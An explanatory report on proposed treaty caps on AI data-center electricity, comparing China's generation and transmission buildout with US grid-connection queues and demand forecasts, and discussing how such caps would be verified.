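# China's Electricity Abundance, US Grid Constraints and Power-Based Caps on AI

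## What a power cap on AI would limit, and what it means for one to bind

A power cap on artificial intelligence is a treaty limit, in megawatts or gigawatts, on the electricity that a country's AI data centers may draw. Discussion of the idea centers on the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. China has far fewer AI chips and gets less computation out of each watt, but it builds power plants and transmission lines much faster than the United States does. The same cap would therefore affect the two countries differently, and it isn't obvious which it would hold back more.

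### Why AI needs electricity

Modern AI systems run on many thousands of specialized chips wired together in data centers. A chip does arithmetic by switching transistors on and off. Each switch uses a little energy, almost all of which becomes heat, and removing that heat from the building takes more electricity. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rates it at 990 trillion operations a second and uses "H100-equivalent" as a unit for that much computing capacity on any hardware. An H100 draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the server around it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put 10,000 of them at roughly 10 megawatts.

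Developers use the chips to train models and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2025 that it expected frontier training to require 5-gigawatt data centers in 2028, along with a broad network of other sites for inference.

A megawatt measures the rate of energy use, like a car's speed, while a megawatt-hour measures the amount used, like the distance the car has covered. A data center that draws one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) around the clock for the 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760,000 megawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. One terawatt-hour spread evenly over a year is a steady draw of about 114 megawatts. National statistics usually give consumption in terawatt-hours, so comparing them with a proposed cap on power requires this conversion. A country that exceeds such a cap for one afternoon is in violation,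 even if its sites idle for the rest of the year.

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment alone draws. Facility power is what the whole data center draws, including cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, and a lower ratio means less overhead. A treaty would have to choose which of the two quantities to cap. At a ratio of 1.25, a site with 100 megawatts of facility power has 80 megawatts for its computers; at 1.1, it has about 91. A cap on facility power therefore rewards efficient cooling, while a cap on IT power requires a meter inside the building. Capping the ratio itself would not be a substitute for either. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026), a critique of European data-center rules, argues that regulating by such metrics gives operators a reason to build larger and more power-hungry sites.

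### Wenger's proposal

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an August 2026 post on his blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes a simple power cap, a negotiated slowdown in which the United States and China limit the gigawatts of data centers they add. He reasons that the next stage of the race is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and that this stage depends heavily on adding massive amounts of capacity. If so, even a coarse limit on additions would cause a significant delay.

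That premise is open to doubt, because a company can also change what its existing chips do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure in which an AI company uses 64 percent of its computation for research into more capable models and 19 percent for serving customers. If that company were barred from adding sites, it could still move some of the customers' share to research. Larsen and Dean would cap the research share instead. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, by about a year.

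Wenger also argues on economic grounds that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so the returns to racing are shrinking while the required investment compounds. He says any lab that slowed down alone would lose its place, but all of them would gain by slowing together. He concedes that a slowdown would probably set off a stock market correction, but prefers one now to a larger one later.

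For verification, Wenger borrows three pillars from the nuclear non-proliferation regime. First, states declare their nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations. Under a power cap, states would declare data centers of a gigawatt or more, which Wenger thinks are easier to find than enrichment plants because satellites can see them and their power and heat signatures are unmistakable. Second, the IAEA keeps accounts of fissile material, backed by seals and cameras. The counterpart would be an account of processors and memory, which pass through a supply chain with only a few chokepoints. The plan would therefore count chips to verify a limit on gigawatts. Third, IAEA inspectors visit declared sites, sometimes at short notice, and a parallel organization could do the same for data centers.

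In Wenger's account, both countries would benefit from the delay. China would have more time to build up domestic demand and rely less on exports. The United States "badly needs to fix its energy policies (including permitting)", and a slowdown would give it time to do so. A pause in data-center construction wouldn't stop either country from working on its own shortage. If the United States spent the capped years building power plants and lines, it would leave the treaty with a smaller power disadvantage than it had at the start. China could use the same years to improve its chips.

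The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, was much more pessimistic in July. It argued that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever it can slow others down while it speeds up. It also called applying arms control to AI a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over it through industrial inputs such as chip factories and talent, which are hard to count and cap. The objection about speed applies only if a cap would stop American construction while leaving China room to build, which depends on the level of the cap and how fast China would otherwise grow.

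A cap's effect also depends on what the treaty counts. Wenger would limit additional data centers, but he doesn't give a number or a rule for dividing the limit between countries. Suppose one country has 30 gigawatts and the other has 6. Allowing each to add 5 gigawatts would bring them to 35 and 11, leaving the 24-gigawatt gap unchanged. Capping each country's total at 20 gigawatts would force the first to shut down a third of its capacity, while the second could more than triple its own.

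### What other proposals count

Few proposals name power as the unit. Wenger's is the clear case from 2026, and the more detailed schemes count computation or chips.

The fullest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. It uses electricity consumption only as one of several signs that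 could lead investigators to unregistered chips.

MIRI's draft would start monitoring at sixteen H100s, which draw about 16 kilowatts, or roughly 1/60,000 of a gigawatt. A site with one gigawatt of H100s, running at half their rated speed, would reach 10^24 operations in about 34 minutes. MIRI's draft would forbid a training run of that size but let the same site serve existing models all year under inspection. A power cap would let the site train continuously and would limit only how many such sites a country could run at once.

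Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set thresholds, all measured in total operations, operations per second or numbers of H100s. The limits on operations per second are the most similar to a power cap because they also restrict a rate. The loosest is 10^20 operations per second, a rate that about 100,000 H100s can reach on roughly 100 megawatts.

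Later work uses similar units. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes a ceiling on training computation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) suggests rules for American companies that could later become international. One option would reserve a minimum share of computation, perhaps 70 percent, for outside customers. Another would let companies automate their research only with models at least nine months old. The same group, the AI Futures Project, also published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence until 2040. In a forum discussion of the scenario, one participant preferred a variant that heavily restricts the supply of computation but lets work on algorithms continue, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. A power cap would be one way to restrict that supply,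 though the participant didn't mention watts.

### The case for watts and the case against

Large sites are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researcher Joshua Clymer's automated classifier of satellite images detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Large sites are recognizable by their cooling equipment. A 2,000-square-meter building with an array of cooling towers beside it is unusual, whereas a one-megawatt site can use the kind of chillers found at hospitals and supermarkets. Most of the computation appears to be in sites large enough to detect. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 summary of the *AI 2040* plan, puts about 99 percent of AI-relevant computation in large data centers that governments could declare.

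Outsiders have not necessarily found every site that could be declared. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs the largest sites from public records and imagery, had identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch wasn't trying to find everything, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Still, if a government were determined to hide facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 to 100 megawatts each. A few of those would be tolerable under a cap of tens of gigawatts, but not under a cap of one gigawatt.

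A cap in watts also works for every chip design. The annotated draft treaty has to define an operation, an AI chip and an H100-equivalent, and to say which number format counts when a chip is faster in one than in another. Its definition of an AI chip comes with a note that an annex would need to be more precise. A new design can make any of these rules out of date, but it still has to draw electricity, which utilities have metered for more than a century. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing international proposals depend on tools that aren't yet good enough for the purpose, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

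The main argument against measuring the cap in watts is that the amount of computation a watt supports varies. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so two countries under the same cap can have very unequal computing capacity, and at present the United States has the advantage. If chips become twice as efficient while the cap stays the same, both countries can double their computation without breaking the treaty. To hold computation level, negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each cut would reopen the negotiations. Better algorithms weaken a power cap further, but a cap on training computation has the same problem, since Finke points out that algorithms and data would keep improving under one.

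A second difficulty is determining which electricity use counts toward the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government estimate that American cryptocurrency mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and single sites run as high as 500 megawatts. Like AI data centers, these mines draw a heavy, even load day and night, so an inspector with only a meter reading couldn't tell for certain whether a site was mining or running AI. A mining site also already has the grid connection that an AI developer would want.

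For reasons like these, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips ahead of searching for data centers. Chips pass through a narrow supply chain and are closer to the activity a treaty would regulate. Advances in distributed training, which lets separate sites work as one, also make the size of any single building less informative. These are strong reasons to count chips as a check on a power cap, but weaker reasons against setting the cap itself in gigawatts, since a national total covers small sites as well as large ones, provided somebody finds them.

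### How much AI power a country would have without a treaty

A cap changes something only if it lies below the level a country would otherwise reach. Such a cap is binding, and the level that the country would otherwise reach, year by year, is its uncapped path. A simple model makes this path the smallest of three quantities, all in gigawatts of IT power:

P = the smallest of E, N × w and B

E is deliverable electricity, meaning what can actually reach AI data centers that year through the grid or from on-site generation (power plants at the data center itself). N is the number of AI chips the country can get, and w is the power that each draws, so N × w is the power its chips could use. B is the construction it can afford. The country's computing capacity is then

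C = P × e

where e is compute per megawatt, in H100-equivalents, with P converted to megawatts.

The three quantities match the constraints that people in the field complain about. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper on AI and global security lists limits on the AI race, including chip factories and lithography machines, skilled workers such as electricians, and the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. It lists electricity supply as a limit for the United States in particular, while its electricity entry for China concerns the side effects of burning coal. Anthropic also describes yearslong American delays over permits, transmission lines and grid connections. In the cost model behind the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, the most important factor is time to power, the wait between deciding to build a data center and having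 electricity to run it.

The model is crude because its limits aren't really independent. A company with enough money can buy gas turbines and skip the wait for the grid, which turns B into E at a price. But the model does show that if chips are the smallest of the three quantities, another hundred power plants add nothing to the uncapped path, a point people tend to miss when they discuss electricity abundance.

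In a hypothetical example, a treaty caps countries A and B at 20 gigawatts of IT power each. A has plenty of chips but too few grid connections, and the opposite is true of B.

| Gigawatts of IT power | A now | A in five years | B now | B in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverable electricity | 30 | 60 | 80 | 300 |
| Chips × watts per chip | 36 | 150 | 6 | 70 |
| Affordable construction | 40 | 90 | 20 | 80 |
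| Uncapped path | 30 | 60 | 6 | 70 |
| Given up under the cap | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

### Four senses of "binds harder"

The cap binds A harder if binding is measured by the gigawatts each side gives up now. A has to switch off 10 gigawatts, while B gives up nothing and can keep building until its capacity has more than tripled. This sense best fits the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint.

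The cap binds B harder when measured by future growth given up, because B gives up 50 gigawatts and A gives up 40. That result depends on a forecast that B will have chips for 70 gigawatts in five years. If the forecast were 15 gigawatts, the cap would never bind B. Negotiators could therefore agree on every fact about the present and still disagree, in good faith, about which side was sacrificing more.

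The answer is different again if we compare how much computation each side has left under the cap. Suppose A gets 2,000 H100-equivalents from each megawatt and B gets 1,000, and neither figure changes. When both are at the cap, A has 40 million H100-equivalents and B has 20 million, so A keeps a two-to-one lead even though it gave up working data centers on the first day. If B's chips became as efficient as A's, the two would have equal computation with no change in either side's power.

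In the last sense, a cap binds a country by taking away bargaining advantage, which is the hardest effect to quantify. What a country can demand in a negotiation depends on its outside option, meaning what it can expect without an agreement. Being able to build more power plants than a rival is worth a lot in an open race, provided chips are available to use the power, but much less once both sides have accepted the same cap. A lead in chips keeps more of its value under the cap because better chips provide more compute per megawatt, which the cap doesn't limit.

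Spare electricity would keep some of its value as preparation for breakout, a rapid expansion beyond the cap after one side leaves the treaty or cheats. Finke, looking for a sensible notice period before withdrawal, found that the fastest completed expansion of a frontier data center took around 4 months and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12. A country with idle power plants and a stock of chips might match that pace, but a country that had to rejoin a queue for grid connections probably would not, unless it generated power on site. The *AI 2040* plan is meant to remove the temptation by ensuring that new computing capacity would be destroyed if the deal broke down, either through kill switches held by the rival or by attacks on sites in third countries, which need not start a world war. Each country would still have the power plants and lines it had built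 at home in the meantime.

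## China's generation and transmission statistics

China's electricity supply affects its uncapped path only through E, the part that could reach AI data centers. The commonly quoted figures make E look larger than it is.

### The official record

Chinese power plants generated 10,575 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué on the 2025 National Economic and Social Development* (2026). That is an average of about 1,207 gigawatts over the year. Yew and Wen's *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026) puts China's output at 2.4 times that of the United States.

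China's nameplate capacity, the most that all its plants could produce at once, was 3,891 gigawatts at the end of the year, more than three times the average output. The country added 543 gigawatts in 2025, according to National Energy Administration data in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article. Since 2021 it has added more capacity than the United States has in its history.

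The National Bureau of Statistics also publishes a generation total for large producers only, which can be misleading in comparisons. This total grew by just 2.2 percent in 2025, to 9,716 terawatt-hours, while national consumption grew by 5 percent. Supply kept up with demand. *China Energy and Emissions Trends* (2026), a briefing from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), explains that the narrower series omits small-scale solar, such as rooftop panels, which accounts for much of the growth.

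The buildout has slowed in 2026. Capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October, including 1,330 of solar and 710 of wind, according to Xinhua's *National Installed Generating Capacity Reaches 4.16 Billion Kilowatts at End of October* (2026). That was 10.9 percent more than a year earlier, compared with growth of 16.1 percent in 2025. In February the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, expected more than 400 gigawatts of additions for the year. By October it expected more than 350, according to National Business Daily's *China Electricity Council Expects Over 350 Gigawatts of New Capacity in 2026* (2026). Demand growth has slowed too. Consumption grew by 3.9 percent in January to September and only 1.6 percent in the third quarter, when eastern and central China had a mild summer, according to Lin's *National Electricity Consumption for the First Three Quarters*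 (2026).

### Nameplate capacity and average output

A solar farm produces nothing at night, and a coal plant may sit idle when other power is cheaper. Chinese statisticians measure how much a plant is used by its running hours, the number of hours it would have to operate at full power to produce its output for the year. Dividing running hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the capacity factor. *2026 Power Industry Analysis* (2026), by the credit-rating agency Lianhe Ratings, reports the China Electricity Council's running hours for 2025, and PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* gives the solar and wind capacity additions. The other additions below are net increases calculated from the statistics bureau's year-end totals and growth rates.

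| Added in 2025 | Nameplate (GW) | Running hours | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 1,088 | 12% | 39 |
| Wind | 119 | 1,979 | 23% | 27 |
| Thermal, mostly coal | 91 | 4,147 | 47% | 43 |
| Hydro | 13 | 3,367 | 38% | 5 |
| Nuclear | 1.6 | 7,809 | 89% | 1.5 |
| Total | 540 | | 21% | 116 |

About 540 gigawatts of nameplate capacity therefore produces an average of 116 gigawatts, and 91 gigawatts of thermal plants generate more electricity than 315 gigawatts of solar panels. An industry outlook covered by China Daily uses higher full-load hours for 2026, about 1,320 for solar and 2,100 for wind, which would raise the total average output by about 10 gigawatts. The statistics bureau's solar output for 2025 fits the lower solar figure better, because it equals roughly 1,120 full-load hours on the year's average capacity.

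Even 116 gigawatts overstates the increase in China's electricity supply. Total generation rose by about 484 terawatt-hours in 2025, which averages 55 gigawatts, a tenth of the headline 543 gigawatts. Thermal plants generated 0.7 percent less than in 2024 although there were more of them, so the average plant produced less. Wind and solar farms that opened late in the year also had little time to generate power.

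### Two forecasts for 2030

Under its Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, China aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity, two-thirds of it renewable, according to Yew and Wen. Energy Connects reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, projects an increase of more than 3,400 gigawatts over five years. The difference between the two figures is nearly half of China's current capacity.

Most of the gap comes from comparing a government target with a forecast of what companies will build. A separate official target, which National Business Daily lists among its July headlines, calls for at least 2,800 gigawatts of wind and solar by 2030. China had about 1,842 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so it needs at least 958 more, close to two-thirds of the 1,500 in the other official target. The two targets are consistent, and developers could easily exceed the wind and solar minimum. Carbon Brief's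 *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) cites an industry forecast of 600 to 980 gigawatts of new wind power alone over five years.

As a rough check against the recent pace of construction, the plan's number looks low and BloombergNEF's now looks high. The plan requires 300 gigawatts a year, less than China is likely to add even in a slow 2026. BloombergNEF's forecast requires 680 a year, well above the 2025 record, and if China adds 350 in 2026, it would have to average about 760 over the next four years. Five years at the 2026 pace would add 1,750 gigawatts, and five at the 2025 pace would add about 2,700. With the mix of plants and running hours from 2025, the plan's 1,500 gigawatts of nameplate capacity would produce about 320 gigawatts on average, and BloombergNEF's 3,400 would produce about 730.

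### How the buildout works

The central government sets targets for capacity and transmission in its five-year plans, and two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, build and run most of the network. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026) reports that State Grid's chairman, Zhang Zhigang, wants investment to be "moderately ahead of demand". The plan is to spend 5 trillion yuan on the grid over five years. Building ahead of demand means that some lines and substations will be partly idle, perhaps for years, but data centers that arrive later can connect to existing equipment. The grid companies and their customers pay for the idle equipment in the meantime.

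Coal plants in China are gradually becoming backup for wind and solar. The National Energy Administration (2026) said at its October briefing that coal's share of generation fell below half for the first time in the first half of 2026 and had reached 49.1 percent by the end of September. Developers nevertheless proposed a record 161 gigawatts of coal plants in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Rush for new coal in China hits record high in 2025*. This is partly because coal plants earn capacity payments for being available, whether or not they run. The brokerage analysts Wang and Huang (2026), in *Power Reform Deepens, Equipment Demand Should Stay Strong*, estimate that the payments roughly cover a plant's fixed costs. Its owner can therefore stay in business while running it for fewer hours, and the grid can still call on it on a windless evening. But according to the study that Carbon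 Brief covers, badly designed payments encourage developers to propose large units, which could slow coal's shift to a flexible supporting role.

Nuclear power gets less attention because its nameplate capacity is small. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) counts 36 Chinese reactors under construction, with 38.9 gigawatts of capacity. At the 2025 capacity factor, they would produce about 35 gigawatts on average, nearly as much as all the solar panels China added in its record year would produce, and they would also generate at night.

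Much of China's best wind and sun is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities, so the country moves power over ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines. Raising the voltage lets a line deliver the same power with less current, and halving the current cuts the heat lost in the wires by three-quarters. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Li (2026) reports that China had 43 UHV lines in service by July 2026 and that State Grid put the capacity for moving power between regions at more than 380 gigawatts. The goal for 2030 is 420 gigawatts.

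In *The National Energy Situation in the First Three Quarters*, Wang (2026) reports 25 direct-current UHV lines with more than 340 gigawatts of capacity, a different count from the October briefing's. The other UHV lines are presumably alternating-current. The capacity figure seems too high for these 25 lines alone, since it implies an average of more than 13.6 gigawatts per line and China's most powerful line is rated at 12. It probably includes ordinary high-voltage links.

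These lines don't run full all year. *New Renewable Generation Equals 97.1 Percent of Growth in Electricity Use* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026) reports that China moved 998 terawatt-hours between regions in 2025. That is less than a tenth of the electricity the country used, and it works out to an average flow of 114 gigawatts, about 30 percent of the capacity State Grid now reports. Wind and solar farms can't keep a line full when the weather is poor, so some of the unused capacity is unavoidable.

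The East Data, West Computing program moves computing closer to the power by steering data centers toward western provinces with cheap wind and solar. Fiber carries the data east. AI training suits this arrangement because no user is waiting for a reply. In August 2026, Hohhot and Ulanqab, two cities in Inner Mongolia, signed 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan ($20.3 billion) with companies including the cloud business of ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok. Some of that money is for chip testing and equipment factories rather than data centers.

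Officials also want data centers to draw power directly from nearby wind and solar farms over dedicated lines. By the end of September, 24 provinces had published rules for such connections, but Wang reports only 12 approved projects for computing sites.

### What Chinese data centers use

Chinese computing centers used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6 percent of national consumption, according to Li. This is an average draw of 19 gigawatts, which covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI. The increase in China's annual generation in 2025 was almost three times the computing centers' consumption. A cap of 20 gigawatts, as in the hypothetical example of countries A and B, would be slightly above the average draw of all China's computing centers that year.

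The National Energy Administration expects data centers' electricity use to grow by more than 100 terawatt-hours a year and reach 800 in 2030, about 6 percent of national use and an average draw of 91 gigawatts. BloombergNEF's estimate for 2030 is far lower, at 2 percent of Chinese demand, or around 30 gigawatts if total demand grows as the officials expect. Both estimates cover all data centers, so AI's share would be smaller. A 50-gigawatt cap on all data centers would hold China far below the official projection but would not constrain it under BloombergNEF's. Which projection proves closer will depend heavily on how many chips China can get.

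The official projection, in which 800 terawatt-hours is about 6 percent of the total, implies that China will use roughly 13,300 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is nearly 3,000 more than in 2025, or about 340 gigawatts on average. The planned 1,500 gigawatts of new capacity would supply about 320 gigawatts on average, so new plants would barely keep up with new demand. Data centers account for about a fifth of that demand. For supply to grow faster than demand, China would have to build more than planned or generate more from its existing plants.

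China could run its thermal plants for many more hours. They operated for an average of 4,147 hours in 2025, and about 410 more hours a year from the plants that existed at the end of 2025 would cover the whole projected increase in electricity demand from computing. China would burn more coal, and the extra demand would have to fall at hours when those plants had spare capacity.

### What "spare" capacity means

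Goldman Sachs predicts that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, around three times the world's expected data-center demand then. The forecast appears in *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far*, the National Association of Manufacturers' summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Energy Connects also reports it, but without the gigawatt figure. Neither source defines "spare", and the amount depends heavily on the definition.

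Subtracting peak demand from nameplate capacity overstates China's spare power, because half of the capacity is wind and solar and demand can be high after dark. Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) gives the China Electricity Council's forecast of peak load as 1,570 to 1,630 gigawatts. Capacity is 4,160 gigawatts, so the difference is more than 2,500 gigawatts.

A stricter calculation counts only plants that can run on demand. Without wind and solar, China has about 2,120 gigawatts of capacity, about 520 more than peak load. The true margin is smaller because repairs always keep some plants offline, hydropower runs low in dry seasons and operators need a reserve for breakdowns. Goldman's 400 gigawatts is plausible as an estimate of this kind of margin. The margin will last until 2030 only if dependable capacity grows as fast as peak demand.

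The Chinese industry is less optimistic about peak capacity. According to *China Electricity Council Releases 2026 Supply and Demand Forecast* (Liao, 2026), the council expected in its February report that more than 400 gigawatts of new nameplate capacity in 2026 would provide only about 100 gigawatts of effective capacity. Peak load would grow by roughly the same amount, so the margin would stay about the same. The council expected supply and demand to balance overall, with tight supply in some regions at peak hours that transfers between provinces would mostly resolve. Wang and Huang predict ample energy but tight peak capacity through 2030.

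Both assessments can be right, because China can have a lot of spare electricity over a year and very little on the hottest evenings. A new AI data center draws power steadily, so its full load adds to the evening peak unless it can cut back or use stored power. China had 167 gigawatts of batteries and other new storage by September 2026, but on average they can run at full power for only 2.6 hours, which helps with an evening peak but does little in a windless week.

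The comparison with world demand also needs updating. If 400 gigawatts is three times the world's data-center demand in 2030, that demand is about 133 gigawatts. Chinese officials now expect computing to draw 91 gigawatts in China alone.

### National totals and a single site

Some of the power in the spare-capacity estimates is available only in the wrong place or at the wrong time. When a line is full or local demand is low, grid operators order wind and solar farms to cut their output, a practice called curtailment. Lianhe Ratings names curtailment as one cause of the fall in running hours. The average for all plants fell by another 214 hours in the first ten months of 2026, to 2,406, according to Yicai's *National Installed Generating Capacity Up 10.9 Percent at End of October* (2026). A data center beside a curtailed solar farm can use the surplus at noon but still needs another supply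 at night.

Data centers compete with other customers for China's electricity. Industry and construction used 6,637 of the 10,368 terawatt-hours that China consumed in 2025, according to China Information News's *Electricity Use Tops 10 Trillion Kilowatt-Hours for the First Time in 2025* (2026). Enerdata's *China's electricity demand rose by 5% in 2025* reports that electricity use for charging and swapping vehicle batteries grew by about 50 percent. If a province has to choose between supplying an aluminum smelter and a data center, the national surplus does little to help the one that goes without.

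Trade between provinces is growing but remains the smaller part of the market. In State Grid's territory, buyers and sellers traded 5,469 terawatt-hours in 2025, including 4,177 within individual provinces, according to the Beijing Power Exchange Center's *2025 Electricity Market Annual Report* (2026). It usually makes sense to use power near where it is produced, so these figures don't prove protectionism. But the National Energy Administration is still working toward a unified national market. Until that market exists, buyers in Jiangsu won't automatically have access to surplus power from Xinjiang.

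Location matters most for services that have to be near their users. Shanghai got 47.8 percent of its electricity from outside the city in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Key Performance Indicators for the Sustainability of Shanghai's Power Supply* (2026). A one-gigawatt data center there would add more than 2 percent to the city's peak demand of 42 gigawatts. The same data center in Inner Mongolia, which sends out more than 100 terawatt-hours a year, could use electricity that would otherwise need long transmission lines to reach customers.

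The totals also don't measure how much the data centers are used. The manufacturers' association reports that Inner Mongolia has more than 100 in operation or development. A building with a grid connection but few working chips is included in that count even though it uses little electricity, so the number of sites can make Chinese AI look larger than it is.

An individual project depends on equipment that doesn't appear in national statistics. Li visited a hall in Zhengzhou, in central China, that holds 100,000 AI processors in about 2,000 square meters. If each draws as much as an H100, the hall needs roughly 100 megawatts, less than a hundredth of one percent of China's average output. The operator still needs a nearby substation with 100 megawatts free, matching transformers, and voltage steady enough to avoid chip errors. David Fishman of the Lantau Group, an energy consultancy, told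 Bloomberg that connecting new data centers to the grid is "a non-issue in China". His remark is more directly relevant to time to power than any national total, though it is one consultant's judgment and not a record of how long projects waited.

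## American queue data, load forecasts and grid shortfalls

Connecting a data center to the grid is a serious problem in the United States. Companies that want to build power plants wait in one interconnection queue, and large users such as data centers wait in another. When power plants are slow to connect, the users wait longer too, because a utility can't promise electricity it doesn't expect to have. The two queues largely determine how much deliverable electricity, E, American AI companies can get from the grid.

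### The queue for power plants

To connect a new power plant, a developer applies to the regional grid operator, which runs a system impact study to simulate how the plant would change flows on existing lines. A facilities study then identifies what equipment the connection needs and how much it will cost. If the developer agrees to pay, it signs an interconnection agreement and builds the plant. Otherwise it usually withdraws, and the operator may have to redo its studies of the remaining projects.

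PJM operates the country's largest grid. Its *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) reports that one batch of applications shrank from 306 projects in the first phase to 216 in the second and 130 in the third. The impact studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or about 15 months in all. S&P Global (2026) reports that 74 percent of the projects PJM has studied since 2020 have withdrawn.

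The national figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, whose July 2026 results the American Public Power Association summarized. Projects with 2,061 gigawatts of capacity, mostly solar farms and batteries, are waiting to connect to the grid, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 at the end of 2023. Only 13 percent of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn. At that rate, today's queue would yield about 270 gigawatts. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years, and reaching operation takes more than five.

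Some withdrawals have causes other than the grid. Developers also need land, permits, buyers and loans, and many applications were probably never serious. More than 40 percent of developers withdraw even after signing an agreement.

Reforms that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission adopted in 2023 seem to be pushing weaker projects out of the queue. Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of projects in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds that developers are also giving up sooner. The median wait before withdrawal fell from 35 months in 2025 to 21 in the first half of 2026. Completion times haven't improved yet. Plants that opened in 2025 had waited a median of 5.9 years, up from 5.1 the year before, but Interconnection.fyi notes that they had applied around 2019 or 2020, before the reforms.

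A shorter queue won't necessarily produce more power. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, argue that PJM's studies no longer hold projects back. Projects totaling about 57 gigawatts have cleared the studies and have an agreement signed or on offer. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects with signed agreements, largely because of permit denials, supply delays and financing that fell through.

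### The queue for data centers

A data-center developer asks a utility for a certain load by a certain date. The utility studies whether its lines, substations and power supply can serve that load, and then they negotiate who pays for upgrades. The utility then orders the equipment, builds the connection and usually raises the site's supply in stages.

Utilities often deliver power later than they promised. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility offers 500 megawatts by 2027 and later says it can't deliver them until 2029, because transformers and high-voltage breakers aren't available sooner. The utility often pays no penalty.

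This queue is even more inflated than the one for power plants. Until recently, an application and its guarantees cost little. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a "frantic search for power" in which speculators could make a quick profit by putting up a few million dollars at most. A developer can also ask several utilities to serve the same planned data center, so one project appears in several queues. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that operators will serve about 28 percent of the more than 1,000 gigawatts requested, or around 280 gigawatts.

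Utilities have started to demand large deposits, letters of credit and commitments to pay for power whether or not the customer uses it. These terms discourage speculators but also apply to serious developers, and in some places even developers who can meet them can't get a connection. The utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-center connections because its grid can't absorb the load, according to the NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy*.

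Counts of individual projects are somewhat more informative. According to figures from the website Data Center Map, cited by China's state news agency Xinhua, the United States has 49.2 gigawatts of data centers in operation, 69.6 under construction and 276.3 planned. The sites under construction would more than double the country's data center capacity.

### Forecasts of demand

The most transparent forecast is Berkeley Lab's. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts with shipments of servers and AI chips, estimates how many are still running each year, and multiplies by the average power each draws. It then adds storage, networking and cooling. It estimates that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Its reference case for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, which would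 raise the average draw from 22 gigawatts to 74.

Smith and colleagues also vary their assumptions one at a time. Cutting chip shipments by 15 percent lowers the 2030 figure to 578 terawatt-hours, and shortening the chips' working life from five years to four lowers it to 590. The largest change comes from server utilization. In the reference case, servers that answer users' requests run at an average of 20 percent of their computing capability, because companies need enough of them for the busiest hours. Raising that to 30 percent, and assuming that idle servers draw more power, brings the total to 782 terawatt-hours with the same equipment. Combining all the assumptions that lower the total gives 521 terawatt-hours, and combining all those that raise it gives 843.

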